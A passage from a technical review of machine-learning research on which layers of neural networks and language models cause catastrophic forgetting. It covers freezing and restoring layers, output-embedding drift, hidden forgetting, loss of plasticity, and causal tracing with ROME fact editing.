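The model assumes that forgetting happens in the last layer, so it can't be evidence that forgetting happens there. It does show that large changes in late weights can be harmless. When the team rotated the second task's features until they had no overlap with the first task's, the final weights changed substantially but the old predictions did not change.

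### Wide networks can forget in their early layers

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found networks in which forgetting occurred in the early layers. They trained a linear probe on each layer of a 19-layer VGG. By layer 7, the probes reached 98% of the network's final accuracy on CIFAR-10. The later layers mostly compressed the representation, until it varied along about as many directions as there were classes. The team call the first part of the network the extractor and the second part the tunnel.

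They trained this kind of network on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate head for each task. They saved both parts of the network after each task, then recombined the saved parts.

| Extractor saved after | Tunnel saved after | First-task accuracy (%) | Second-task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task | First task | 92.0 | 56.8 |
| First task | Second task | 92.5 | 58.0 |
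| Second task | Second task | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| Second task | First task | 50.7 | 93.7 |

Restoring the old tunnel did nothing for the first task, while restoring the old extractor brought back all the lost accuracy. A new linear classifier on top of the changed extractor reached only 74.4% on the first task, so the damage went beyond a bad connection to the output. (It isn't quite comparable with the near-complete recovery in the 2020 experiments, where the classifier could use activations from throughout the network.)

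The late layers were harmless here because both tasks had five classes. When the first task had seven classes and the second had three, the tunnel from the second task performed poorly on the first. A tunnel that has learned to compress its input into about three directions will separate seven classes poorly.

Masarczyk and colleagues attribute the conflict with the 2020 results mainly to width. The usual VGG has 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 channels in its five stages, while the one Ramasesh and colleagues used had 16, 32, 64, 128 and 128. A convolution with a quarter of the input and output channels has about a sixteenth of the weights. Masarczyk and colleagues repeated the layer resets at a quarter of the normal width, at normal width and at double width, and the narrow networks behaved differently from the wide ones. They conclude that which layers forget depends on several factors, and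 that in some settings the late layers do not contribute to forgetting.

In the 2020 study, networks of different widths forgot roughly the same amount, though their number of weights varied about tenfold. This doesn't contradict the width explanation, because that test measured how much the networks forgot, not which layers were responsible. The explanation fits less well with a result from networks trained on all of CIFAR-10, where cutting the width to a quarter moved the start of the tunnel only from layer 7 to layer 8. Narrow networks therefore have tunnels too, so something else about them must make their late layers forget. The width explanation also concerns VGGs, whereas the 2020 team found the late-layer pattern in ResNets and DenseNets as well.

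The strength of a tunnel depends on the training data. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 image networks and found strong tunnels in 39, medium ones in 13, weak ones in 8 and practically none in 4. More classes, higher-resolution images, and random cropping and flipping of the training images all weakened the tunnel. The number of weights per training example mattered less. They also report that tunnels strongly affect forgetting, contrary to the 2023 result, but the two teams may be describing different layers. Harun and colleagues start the tunnel where probes get worse on unfamiliar datasets. In one of their networks, the tunnel therefore started at layer 9, while the accuracy threshold used in 2023 would have started it at layer 14.

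### Rare words in a language model's output

The head of a language model is a matrix with one row, or output embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, has 151,936 of them. The model scores token t by multiplying its row w_t with the final vector h, then turns the scores into probabilities p_t. The gradient for each row is

∂L/∂w_t = (p_t − 1) h if t is the correct next token, and p_t h otherwise

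During training on Korean text, many English tokens are never the correct answer, but their rows still get a gradient at every position, and it always pushes their scores down. These tokens are therefore less protected than facts whose keys stay inactive. Each push is tiny because p_t is tiny, but the pushes point in the same direction, so Adam still takes nearly full-size steps.

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) tested whether this drift causes forgetting. They trained language models on 40 million tokens of Korean, froze one group of weights at a time, and measured how much this reduced the rise in loss on English text and code. They grouped the weights by location and by √v, Adam's running measure of gradient size. The table gives the percentage of forgetting that freezing prevented and, in brackets, the percentage change in how much Korean the model learned. "Body"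 means everything between the input and output embeddings.

| Model | Output embeddings, small gradients | Body, small gradients | Body, large gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4 (+5.2) | 2.7 (+8.6) | 56.3 (−40.7) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7 (+2.0) | −1.3 (+0.3) | 43.8 (−23.8) |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0 (+0.1) | 0.2 (−0.5) | 57.0 (−13.5) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3 (+1.6) | 0.7 (−0.3) | 25.5 (−1.0) |
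| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0 (+4.4) | 0.2 (0.0) | 26.8 (−36.3) |

Far more output embeddings than body weights have small gradients, so the team also froze equal numbers of weights in both places. Freezing that many weights in the body prevented between 0.4% and 12.3% of forgetting in these five models.

Han and colleagues conclude that forgetting is concentrated in the output embeddings of rare tokens. The last column of the table supports a narrower claim, that the output embeddings are distinctive because the models could keep them fixed without learning any less. In three of the five models, freezing the body weights with large gradients prevented more forgetting than freezing the output embeddings did. But it also stopped the models from learning much of the Korean, because the same weights were responsible for both the forgetting and the learning. The output embeddings are also not always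 "late" in the network. Qwen2.5-0.5B uses the same matrix for its input and output embeddings, so its main site of forgetting is at both ends.

How much a model forgot depended on the new data. The team calculated vocabulary deficiency, the share of positions in the old test texts whose correct token appears fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia-410M, it was 33.9% with maths as the new data, and the loss on old text rose by 0.043. With code, the deficiency was 55.9% and the loss rose by 0.080. With Korean, the deficiency was 63.2% and the loss rose by 0.657. Korean was trained at a higher learning rate, which made its loss increase about four times as large, but even a quarter of that increase is about twice the increase for code.

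The new data also affected where the forgetting happened. In Pythia-410M, freezing the MLPs prevented 27.9% of forgetting when the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of English instructions with answers, and 8.2% when it was fine-tuned on KoAlpaca, a Korean counterpart. Raising Adam's constant ε for the output embedding matrix alone, which slows updates to embeddings with small gradients, prevented 14.6% with Alpaca and 29.8% with KoAlpaca. So in this model, the main site of forgetting moved from the MLPs to the output embeddings when the data introduced new vocabulary.

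The shift is less clear in the larger Pythia-1.4B. Slowing the output embeddings prevented 5.6% of forgetting with Alpaca and 33.1% with KoAlpaca, but freezing the MLPs also prevented more with KoAlpaca, 47.8% compared with 39.7%. The comparison is less certain because the model's learning rate was ten times higher for KoAlpaca. Freezing attention also prevented 42.7% of KoAlpaca forgetting in the smaller model and 30.2% in the larger one, with almost no reduction in learning. Han and colleagues leave open what attention contributes. New vocabulary seems to add forgetting at the output without removing it from the rest of the network.

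#### Freezing and restoring can give different answers

The drift in the output embeddings was easy to prevent but very hard to undo. After ordinary training on Korean, the team subtracted the direction in which the absent tokens' rows had moved together. This reversed at most 4.6% of the forgetting across three models. Removing the rest of those rows' movement made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as bad. The team's explanation is that the rows also pick up smaller corrections as they drift, which protect the old abilities, and editing the rows afterwards destroys these corrections or leaves them useless.

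A researcher who only restored weights after training would have concluded that the output embeddings cause almost no forgetting. The resets and swaps in image networks can mislead in the same way. If restoring a layer brings an ability back, changes to that layer contributed to the forgetting, but if it doesn't, the layer may still have started damage that other weights have since adapted to.

### Restoring layers after training on new languages

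Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, restored parts of a language model and traced most of its lost reading ability to the middle layers. They continued the pretraining of Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, on text in 32 languages. The model's average perplexity on those languages fell from 10.19 to 7.20 and its translations improved, but its accuracy on Belebele, a multilingual reading-comprehension test, fell from 69.9% to 60.2%.

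They then moved one group of layers, G, part or all of the way back to its old weights:

θ_G(α) = θ_G⁰ + α (θ_G^new − θ_G⁰)

The group of layers has its new weights at α = 1 and its old weights at α = 0, while all other layers keep their new weights. Fully restoring the old weights of the middle 19 layers raised accuracy on Belebele by 7.69 points, more than restoring those of the first nine or the last six, and accuracy rose steadily as α fell.

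A group of 19 layers has an obvious advantage over a group of six, so Ahuja and Blevins also restored six layers at a time. The table gives the changes relative to the fully retrained model, with layers numbered from 0. ChrF scores a translation out of 100 by the character sequences it shares with a reference translation.

| Layers restored | Reading comprehension (points) | Translation (ChrF) |
|---|---|---|
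| 0–5 | +2.2 | +0.26 |
| 5–10 | +4.1 | +0.75 |
| 10–15 | +5.9 | −3.47 |
| 24–29 | −0.3 | −4.28 |
| 27–32 | +0.4 | −18.50 |
| 28–33 | +0.7 | −8.00 |

The late layers contributed almost nothing to the loss in reading comprehension. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Zhao and colleagues that forgetting happens mainly in late layers and that middle layers store content stably, although they studied supervised fine-tuning and a different kind of data. Layers 10 to 15 contributed most to the loss in comprehension and also to the gain in translation, so whether their changes count as damage depends on the test.

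Some of the effects in the table may come from combining layers that never trained together. Restoring layers 27 to 32 hurt translation more than twice as much as restoring layers 28 to 33, although the two groups share five layers. Restoring the first group leaves a retrained final layer on top of restored ones. Yosinski and colleagues saw accuracy fall in image networks when neighbouring layers no longer fitted each other, and something similar could be happening here.

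The same late layers had the opposite effect in a model trained only on Austronesian languages, such as Javanese and Samoan. That model gave empty answers 38.9% of the time. Restoring layers 27 to 32 cut that share to 7.0% and raised the model's ChrF score from 29.7 to 40.3. Much of what looked like poor translation was a failure to produce any output.

For reading comprehension, freezing layers 10 to 15 during training helped about as much as restoring them afterwards. In models trained on one language family at a time, average accuracy was 71.1% with freezing, 71.2% with restoring, and 69.6% with neither. All of these results come from a single model with four billion weights, so the layer numbers may not apply to other models.

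### What decides where forgetting happens

The overlap in the frozen-feature model matters in every layer. Under plain gradient descent, a step on a new example with incoming activation h_new and error signal δ changes the layer's result for an old example with incoming activation h_old, before the activation function, by

ΔW h_old = −η (h_new · h_old) δ

The change is large where old and new examples activate the layer in similar ways and the new task also produces a large error there. This formula does not favour a particular depth. Two image tasks may share early features that suit both but conflict near the output, which would give the 2020 pattern. If the second task needs different early features but can reuse the compression in the late layers, the result is the 2023 pattern.

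Width affects how much room two tasks have to stay apart. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, worked this out exactly for linear regression on two tasks. The second task has the same labels as the first, but its data are rotated within a random fraction α of the dimensions, so a higher α means less similar tasks. With many more weights than the data need, the worst-case expected forgetting, suitably scaled, approaches

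α² (1 − α)²

which is highest at α = ½ and zero when the tasks are either identical or as different as possible. With only just enough weights, it is 2α, and the least similar tasks interfere most. The rule that intermediate similarity is worst therefore holds for large models and can fail for small ones. The type of similarity matters too. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) treats similarity in features and similarity in readouts separately, and finds that with one of them fixed, forgetting usually peaks at an intermediate level of the other. Neither analysis predicts which layer of a deep network will forget, but both show why results from a narrow network and one pair of tasks may not hold elsewhere.

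Vocabulary overlap is the easiest of these factors to check before training, because it only requires counting tokens. Han and colleagues compared maths, code and Korean on three models, and in each model vocabulary deficiency ranked the three correctly by forgetting. But across ten combinations of model and data, its rank correlation with forgetting was only 0.60. A developer can use it to compare datasets for one model, but not to predict how much that model will forget.

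## What freezing layers protects and what it costs

Freezing is the most direct way to keep training away from chosen weights. It guarantees that those weights have the same values afterwards, but the network may come to use them differently. Suppose a frozen layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W. If training elsewhere changes that input to h + Δh, the layer's result changes by

W Δh

although W is the same as before. A frozen block that starts at the input avoids this problem. If the embeddings and layers 1 to k all stay fixed, the vector leaving layer k is exactly what it was for any given text. Freezing only layer 20 gives no such guarantee, because layers 1 to 19 can send it something new.

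Freezing a network's early layers prevents training from erasing a fact stored there, but later layers may still suppress the fact by no longer responding to it or by learning to cancel it, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment with birthdays.

In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) tested how much it matters when the inputs to frozen neurons change. An eight-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-100 learned to recognise digits while 70% of its neurons stayed frozen. In one version, Aguilar also cut every connection from a trainable neuron to a frozen one, so training could not change the frozen neurons' inputs. With these cuts, freezing the neurons that contributed most to their layer's output kept accuracy on the old classes at 57.3%, compared with 52.1% for an earlier selection rule, DEFT, and 32.6% for training the whole network at a twentieth of the learning rate. The networks with frozen neurons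 reached about 81% accuracy on the digits. Without the cuts, freezing the neurons that contributed most preserved less accuracy than freezing randomly chosen ones. In a transformer, these connections are hard to cut because all layers share the running vector.

### Forgetting and the number of new facts learned

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared what happens when different parts of a transformer are free to change. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 16,000 short factual questions, such as which country a place is in. Before fine-tuning, the model reliably answered half of them correctly and never got the other half right. To measure forgetting, they tested it on other facts it already knew, outside the training data. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% after the model learned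 the answer format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy didn't fall when they left the unknown facts out of the training data.

They repeated the experiment with most of the model frozen, training only certain matrices in every layer. In attention, the query and key matrices determine which tokens the model reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. The figures are percentages of correct answers after training.

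| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in the training data | Held-out old facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, query | 0.6 | 91.2 | 90.1 |
| Attention, key | 0.6 | 94.4 | 92.7 |
| Attention, value | 0.5 | 92.0 | 90.1 |
| Attention, output | 0.6 | 94.1 | 92.5 |
| All attention | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| MLP, value vectors | 8.6 | 95.6 | 91.8 |
| MLP, other matrices | 24.2 | 97.7 | 88.3 |
| Whole MLP | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
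| Everything | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| Everything, no new facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on how many new facts the model learns, not on which weights it uses to learn them. They call the relation monotone, which is slightly too strong. The four models with only a single attention matrix trained all learned about 0.6% of the new facts, but their accuracy on old facts ranged from 90.1% to 92.7%. The two with the lowest accuracy on old facts also did worst on the known facts in their training data, so they may have learned the answer format less well.

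The results are evidence against location as the cause of forgetting. Training only the value vectors left accuracy on old facts at 91.8%, higher than training only the query matrices did. Accuracy should have dropped sharply if the value vectors held the old facts and forgetting came from disturbing them. The team also report that in models with 7 and 8 billion weights, training all of attention no longer prevented forgetting, and only training a single attention matrix did. So the same kind of module can be safe to train in one model and harmful in another, depending on how many facts the module can learn.

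The table alone can't settle the question, because this model learned many facts only in settings that involved the MLP. The table also compares module types across all layers, so it doesn't test whether depth matters.

#### Similar names cause more forgetting

In further experiments, forgetting depended on how closely the new names resembled real ones, so the number of new facts isn't the underlying cause either. The model was trained on invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model learned every new fact in both cases. With a million new facts, accuracy on old facts fell by 39 points for the realistic names and by at most 4 points for the identifiers. Another test used 10,000 new facts and added two intermediate kinds of name. Across the four kinds, forgetting rose from 2.1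 to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points as the names' representations became more similar to those of real cities.

Their explanation treats the model as a store of keys and answers. To a first approximation, learning answer a for a new subject changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

Δs_y = η · [u_y · (u_a − ū)] · (k_new · k_old)

Here k is a subject's internal representation, u an answer's output embedding, and ū the average output embedding under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the same kind of overlap that determines how much tasks interfere with each other. Small disturbances add up as the model learns many new facts, and it loses the old answer when another answer scores higher. The model should therefore forget the facts it knew less firmly first. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, accuracy fell by about 21 points on facts it had known only under some prompts, against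 about 13 on those it had known reliably.

Self-distillation also lets a model learn the new facts with little forgetting and nothing frozen. Training penalizes the model when its output probabilities move away from those of an earlier snapshot. Accuracy on old facts then fell by only about 2 points, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Several methods that limited weight changes instead left accuracy on old facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

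Freezing has a modest drawback when the new data is mostly about style. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, training only attention reduced accuracy on old facts by 0.9 points from the peak, compared with 7.4 for ordinary fine-tuning. However, a judge model rated the attention-only model's answers better 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.3% after self-distillation.

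Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, also found an alternative to freezing when they alternated reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on maths problems. Freezing the weights that reinforcement learning had changed most raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's average score from 34.0 to 38.4. Applying the supervised loss only to tokens the model was unsure about, with no weights frozen, raised it to 39.2. Combining the two methods raised it to 40.0, so most of the gain was possible without freezing.

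### Choosing what to freeze, or adding new weights

Aguilar's experiments with language models show that which weights are frozen can matter even when the models learn the same amount. Aguilar trained Qwen3-1.7B on 150 invented facts for 40 epochs, at a learning rate high enough to do serious damage, and measured its old abilities by its lowest score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and science, where guessing gives about 25%. All the versions in the table got about 99% of the new facts right.

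| Frozen weights | Old abilities (%) |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 57.7 |
| None | 26.3 |
| Attention | 35.6 |
| Attention and 35% of MLP weights, at random | 42.6 |
| Attention and 35% of MLP weights, by drift-value | 50.2 |
| Attention and 35% of MLP weights, by Fisher score | 51.1 |

Drift-value is Aguilar's estimate of how much a change to one weight would disturb the network's output. For the weight that connects input j to result i, it is

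π_ij = r_i² · E[x_j²]

where x_j is the input and r_i measures how strongly the result affects what follows. The weight's current value doesn't appear in the formula, so the score is not a map of where old abilities are stored. It selects places where new changes would do the most damage. The Fisher score, which uses squared gradients of the loss, did about equally well.

This complicates Kaplan and colleagues' conclusion but doesn't overturn it. They compared settings that learned very different numbers of facts and tested memory for individual facts, whereas Aguilar held new learning constant and tested general abilities. The gain from choosing weights by drift-value, rather than at random, was also larger in a vision model, DINOv3, as it learned to recognise three-dimensional shapes. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 72.8% to 9.7% with only attention frozen, to 18.7% with random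 MLP weights frozen as well, and to 44.0% when those MLP weights were chosen by drift-value instead. Accuracy on the shapes was almost the same for random and chosen weights, at 88.8% and 88.2%.

A developer can also freeze all the old weights and add new ones. Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026), in *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, double the MLPs by copying every key and giving each copy half of the original value vector:

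Σ m_i v_i = Σ m_i (½v_i) + Σ m_i (½v_i)

At first, the enlarged model computes exactly what the old one did. Training then changes only the second copy. This protection requires a larger model, with about 60% more weights than the original.

The team trained Gemma 3 1B on translation, entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), science questions and maths, with full fine-tuning as the baseline. They measured old abilities with WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. After full fine-tuning on translation or entailment, WinoGrande accuracy fell almost to zero, while the enlarged model kept nearly all of its accuracy and did at least about as well on the new task. WinoGrande offers two options per question, so a model that had only forgotten how pronouns work should still get about half right by guessing. The fully fine-tuned model had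 probably stopped giving answers in the expected form.

The enlarged model did better on maths when the team also trained the old keys, leaving all value vectors frozen. With this setup, WinoGrande accuracy declined gradually as they enlarged more layers. Training had changed the keys that determine when the frozen value vectors are active.

Enlarging only the nine or ten layers that had changed most in a trial run of ordinary fine-tuning worked as well as enlarging every layer. The best places for new weights probably depend on the task, since the most complex updates were in early layers for entailment, in middle and late layers for translation, and in nearly all layers for maths.

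Aguilar's warning about changed inputs also applies here, because new units in an early layer add to the vector that later frozen layers take as input. But if training changed only the new copies, deleting them and doubling the old value vectors would restore the original model exactly, so anything the model seems to have forgotten is still in its weights.

### Abilities that disappear and return

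Ordinary fine-tuning can also hide content without destroying it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) taught a language model facts about 100,000 invented people and then trained it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

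A relearning test like Deeb and Roger's showed that the old facts were still there. The model was retrained on half of the old questions and tested on the other half. It got nearly 100% right when the test followed the first 150 steps of new training, and 96% when it followed the last. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of task alignment, the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given kind of question.

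After ordinary sequential training, accuracy on the old questions was 11%. Freezing the input embeddings and the first seven layers, and stopping once the model had learned the new task, raised it to 44%. Mixing in 20% of the old data gave 77%. Freezing thus recovered less than half of the accuracy that the retraining test showed was recoverable.

The evidence that early layers are special is mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that after the first 150 steps, updates to the early layers pointed in very different directions from the updates that had taught the old task. But their mathematical bound on the total shift in the output grows with the number of layers that change, regardless of their position, so by that bound alone, freezing late layers should help too.

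Freezing too many layers also interfered with learning. After Pythia-410M learned ten batches of new concepts, its average recall was 36.0% with no layers frozen, 42.2% with the first two frozen after the first batch, and 30.3% with the first six frozen throughout. On eight instruction-following tasks, which needed less new knowledge, Llama 3 8B scored 47.4% with no layers frozen, a best of 53.2% with three, and 51.9% with six.

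#### A shift shared by all the old facts

Palit, Draye and colleagues (*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, 2026) explain in more detail how facts become hidden. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people whose answers came from separate lists, then on new people whose answers all came from the second list. Recall of the first group fell to 53% by step 30, rose to 93% as the model learned the new facts, and later declined to 75%. The model never saw the first group again, so the recovery came from facts it had kept.

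All the questions have similar wording, so their keys share a common part of strength α. Early in training, the errors on the new facts agree that answers from the second list should score higher. This moves the internal vector of every old fact in the same direction:

dh_old/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right answer loses to answers from the second list, but 97% of the old facts in the first group still ranked it first within their own list. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to a fixed length, so a large shared shift leaves less room for the part that tells facts apart. Once the new facts need that part, training withdraws some of the shift. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate, and these cause the slow decline at the end.

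The shared shift has no single location in the network. When the researchers restored groups of weights at the lowest point, the MLPs accounted for 46% of the shift and attention's value and output matrices for 47%. But within each matrix, the shift is concentrated in one direction. In OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, removing the strongest direction from the update to each of 112 matrices restored most of the lost recall, while removing random directions of the same size had no effect. Without this edit, recall of old facts recovered only when the new answers were arbitrary. When the model learned which companies made real products, the type of product hinted at the maker, so the shift remained useful and the old facts stayed hidden.

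A developer can therefore learn little from a fall in accuracy about how much content has been lost. If the shared shift alone caused the fall, repeating a few old examples may restore many others. In Palit and colleagues' simplest model, repeating 16 of 128 old facts during training raised the lowest recall of the rest from 17% to 50%. But it raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%, because it did little to prevent the slow, fact-specific damage. Further training may thus gradually erase content that is only hidden at first. When someone tries to remove content, apparent rapid forgetting may be a shift that later training reverses.

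### When a network stops learning well

Freezing deliberately limits learning. Han and colleagues found rare-token output embeddings that they could freeze with almost no harm to learning, but freezing useful weights usually impairs learning more. Even with nothing frozen, networks can become worse at learning new material, which researchers call loss of plasticity to distinguish it from forgetting.

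Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that networks can become worse at learning new tasks as they train on a long series of them. Each task was to tell two ImageNet classes apart. Accuracy reached 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the networks did at best slightly better than a linear classifier. In related experiments, many units became almost inactive. Resetting a tiny share of little-used units at each step kept the networks able to learn, and a penalty on large weights also helped.

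Larger language models lose plasticity later. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting embeddings, on eight languages in rotation. They repeatedly tested how fast a copy of each model learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned it more slowly, and the number of training tokens before this slowdown began grew roughly as the 0.83 power of model size. Extrapolating the trend to a billion weights gives an onset at about 1.8 trillion tokens. Three small models also lost plasticity when the languages were mixed throughout training, so the loss doesn't require abrupt changes of task.

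The internal signs of plasticity loss were uneven across layers. More than 95% of MLP units were nearly inactive in the eighth layer of the 53-million-weight model, and nearly 80% were in the tenth layer of the 106-million-weight model. The models' sizes and proportions imply that they had nine and eleven layers, so these layers were next to last. But the 12-million-weight model lost more plasticity without a continuing rise in inactive units, so inactive units can't fully explain the loss.

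*Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a 12-block image model trained on 200 tasks. In the deeper blocks, representations came to vary along fewer directions and weights grew faster, and the MLPs deteriorated more than attention. Yet freezing the first 11 blocks improved performance on the task sequence, even though only the last block and the classifier could still learn. The team suggest that conflicting tasks had been disrupting the early blocks, so the problem may not start in the layers with the clearest damage. Resetting little-used MLP units barely helped this model, but an optimiser that adjusts the size of updates helped considerably more.

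## Whether facts are best edited where they appear to be stored

Freezing and fine-tuning affect many facts at once. Fact editing is meant to change just one, such as the city where a model places the Space Needle, without affecting anything else. Most editing methods first locate the fact in the network and then change the weights there. If this approach is right, an edit should work best in the layers where the fact appears to be stored. Researchers can test this by editing the same fact at many layers.

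### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the most common way of locating a fact. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save its internal vector for every token at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
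3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

The more the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the more the restored vector contributes to the answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express the recovery as a fraction of what the noise took away:

effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

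For this prompt, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise. Suppose restoring one layer's state raised it to 0.4 (an invented figure). The effect would be 0.399 / 0.922, or about 43% of the lost probability.

Restoring a layer can have a large effect even if that layer doesn't hold the fact. Restoring the vector at layer 1, for example, gives later layers an intact "Space Needle" from which they can look up the city. Meng and colleagues checked for this by holding the MLPs at their corrupted outputs. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers still did, so the MLPs in between must do much of the retrieval.

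Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact equally well.

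### How ROME rewrites a fact

To test this account, the team built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes only one MLP's second matrix, W, whose columns are the value vectors. The MLP's output is Wk, where k is the list of all the layer's activations. ROME treats the whole pattern k as the key for a subject, rather than looking for one row that stores the fact.

To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the key k\*, the average of the layer's activations at the last token of "Space Needle" after various random openings. It then uses gradient descent to find an output v\* that would make the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key produces the new output:

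W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C records which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) · (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

which is small when k has little overlap with k\*, after allowing for common patterns. The edit has rank one because it adds a single column multiplied by a single row, although it can alter every number in the matrix.

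The formula does not require the layer to have held the old fact. Wk\* is whatever the layer currently adds for the Space Needle, and ROME replaces it with v\*, even if Wk\* had nothing to do with Seattle.

On GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new, false answer more probable than the true one in practically all of 7,500 test cases, and in 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the model preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers, edits carried over to new wordings best at layer 18, close to the layers with the largest average tracing effects. They took this to confirm that they had found where the model stores facts.

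Researchers have since built several variants. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, list MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once; R-ROME, which makes repeated edits more stable; and EMMET, which treats ROME and MEMIT as cases of one problem. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same update to a language model that doesn't use attention. Tracing is still a common way to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, averages the effects over 100 prompts for each model and edits the block of layers with the largest total.

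### Testing the link fact by fact

Tracing and editing results could agree on average even if the location of an individual fact didn't matter. Layer 6 might be a good place to edit every fact in a model, including those that tracing puts at layer 18. Hase and colleagues therefore compared tracing and editing one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion weights, completed correctly. Many of these facts had their largest tracing effects in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

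They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured success by the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

At layer 6, the layer ROME edits by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts that seemed to be stored there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

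The choice of layer matters less in practice than the 94.7% suggests. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance must come from edits failing at the last layer. The high scores elsewhere also left little variation for tracing to predict. On reworded prompts, which are a harder test, the layer explained 27.9% of the variance in success, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. Tracing did a little better on this measure but was still a poor guide.

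Hase and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts, and when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. They also analyzed 74 facts separately because their tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so the link should have appeared there if diffuse storage had been hiding it. Tracing still explained only 0.2 percentage points more than the layer alone.

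### Four altered editing problems

Replacing a fact might be the wrong task for this comparison, because tracing measures how the model recovers a true answer, whereas ROME inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems. The table illustrates each with a prompt about the Autonomous University of Madrid, which is in Spain. The last two columns show how much of the variance in rewrite scores, in percentage points, tracing explained beyond what the choice of layer already explained.

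| Problem | Prompt | Aim of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (original) | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Make the answer from the noised run more likely | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.0 | 1.1 |
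| Fact forcing | Noised subject | Make "Spain" more likely | 0.3 | 3.2 |

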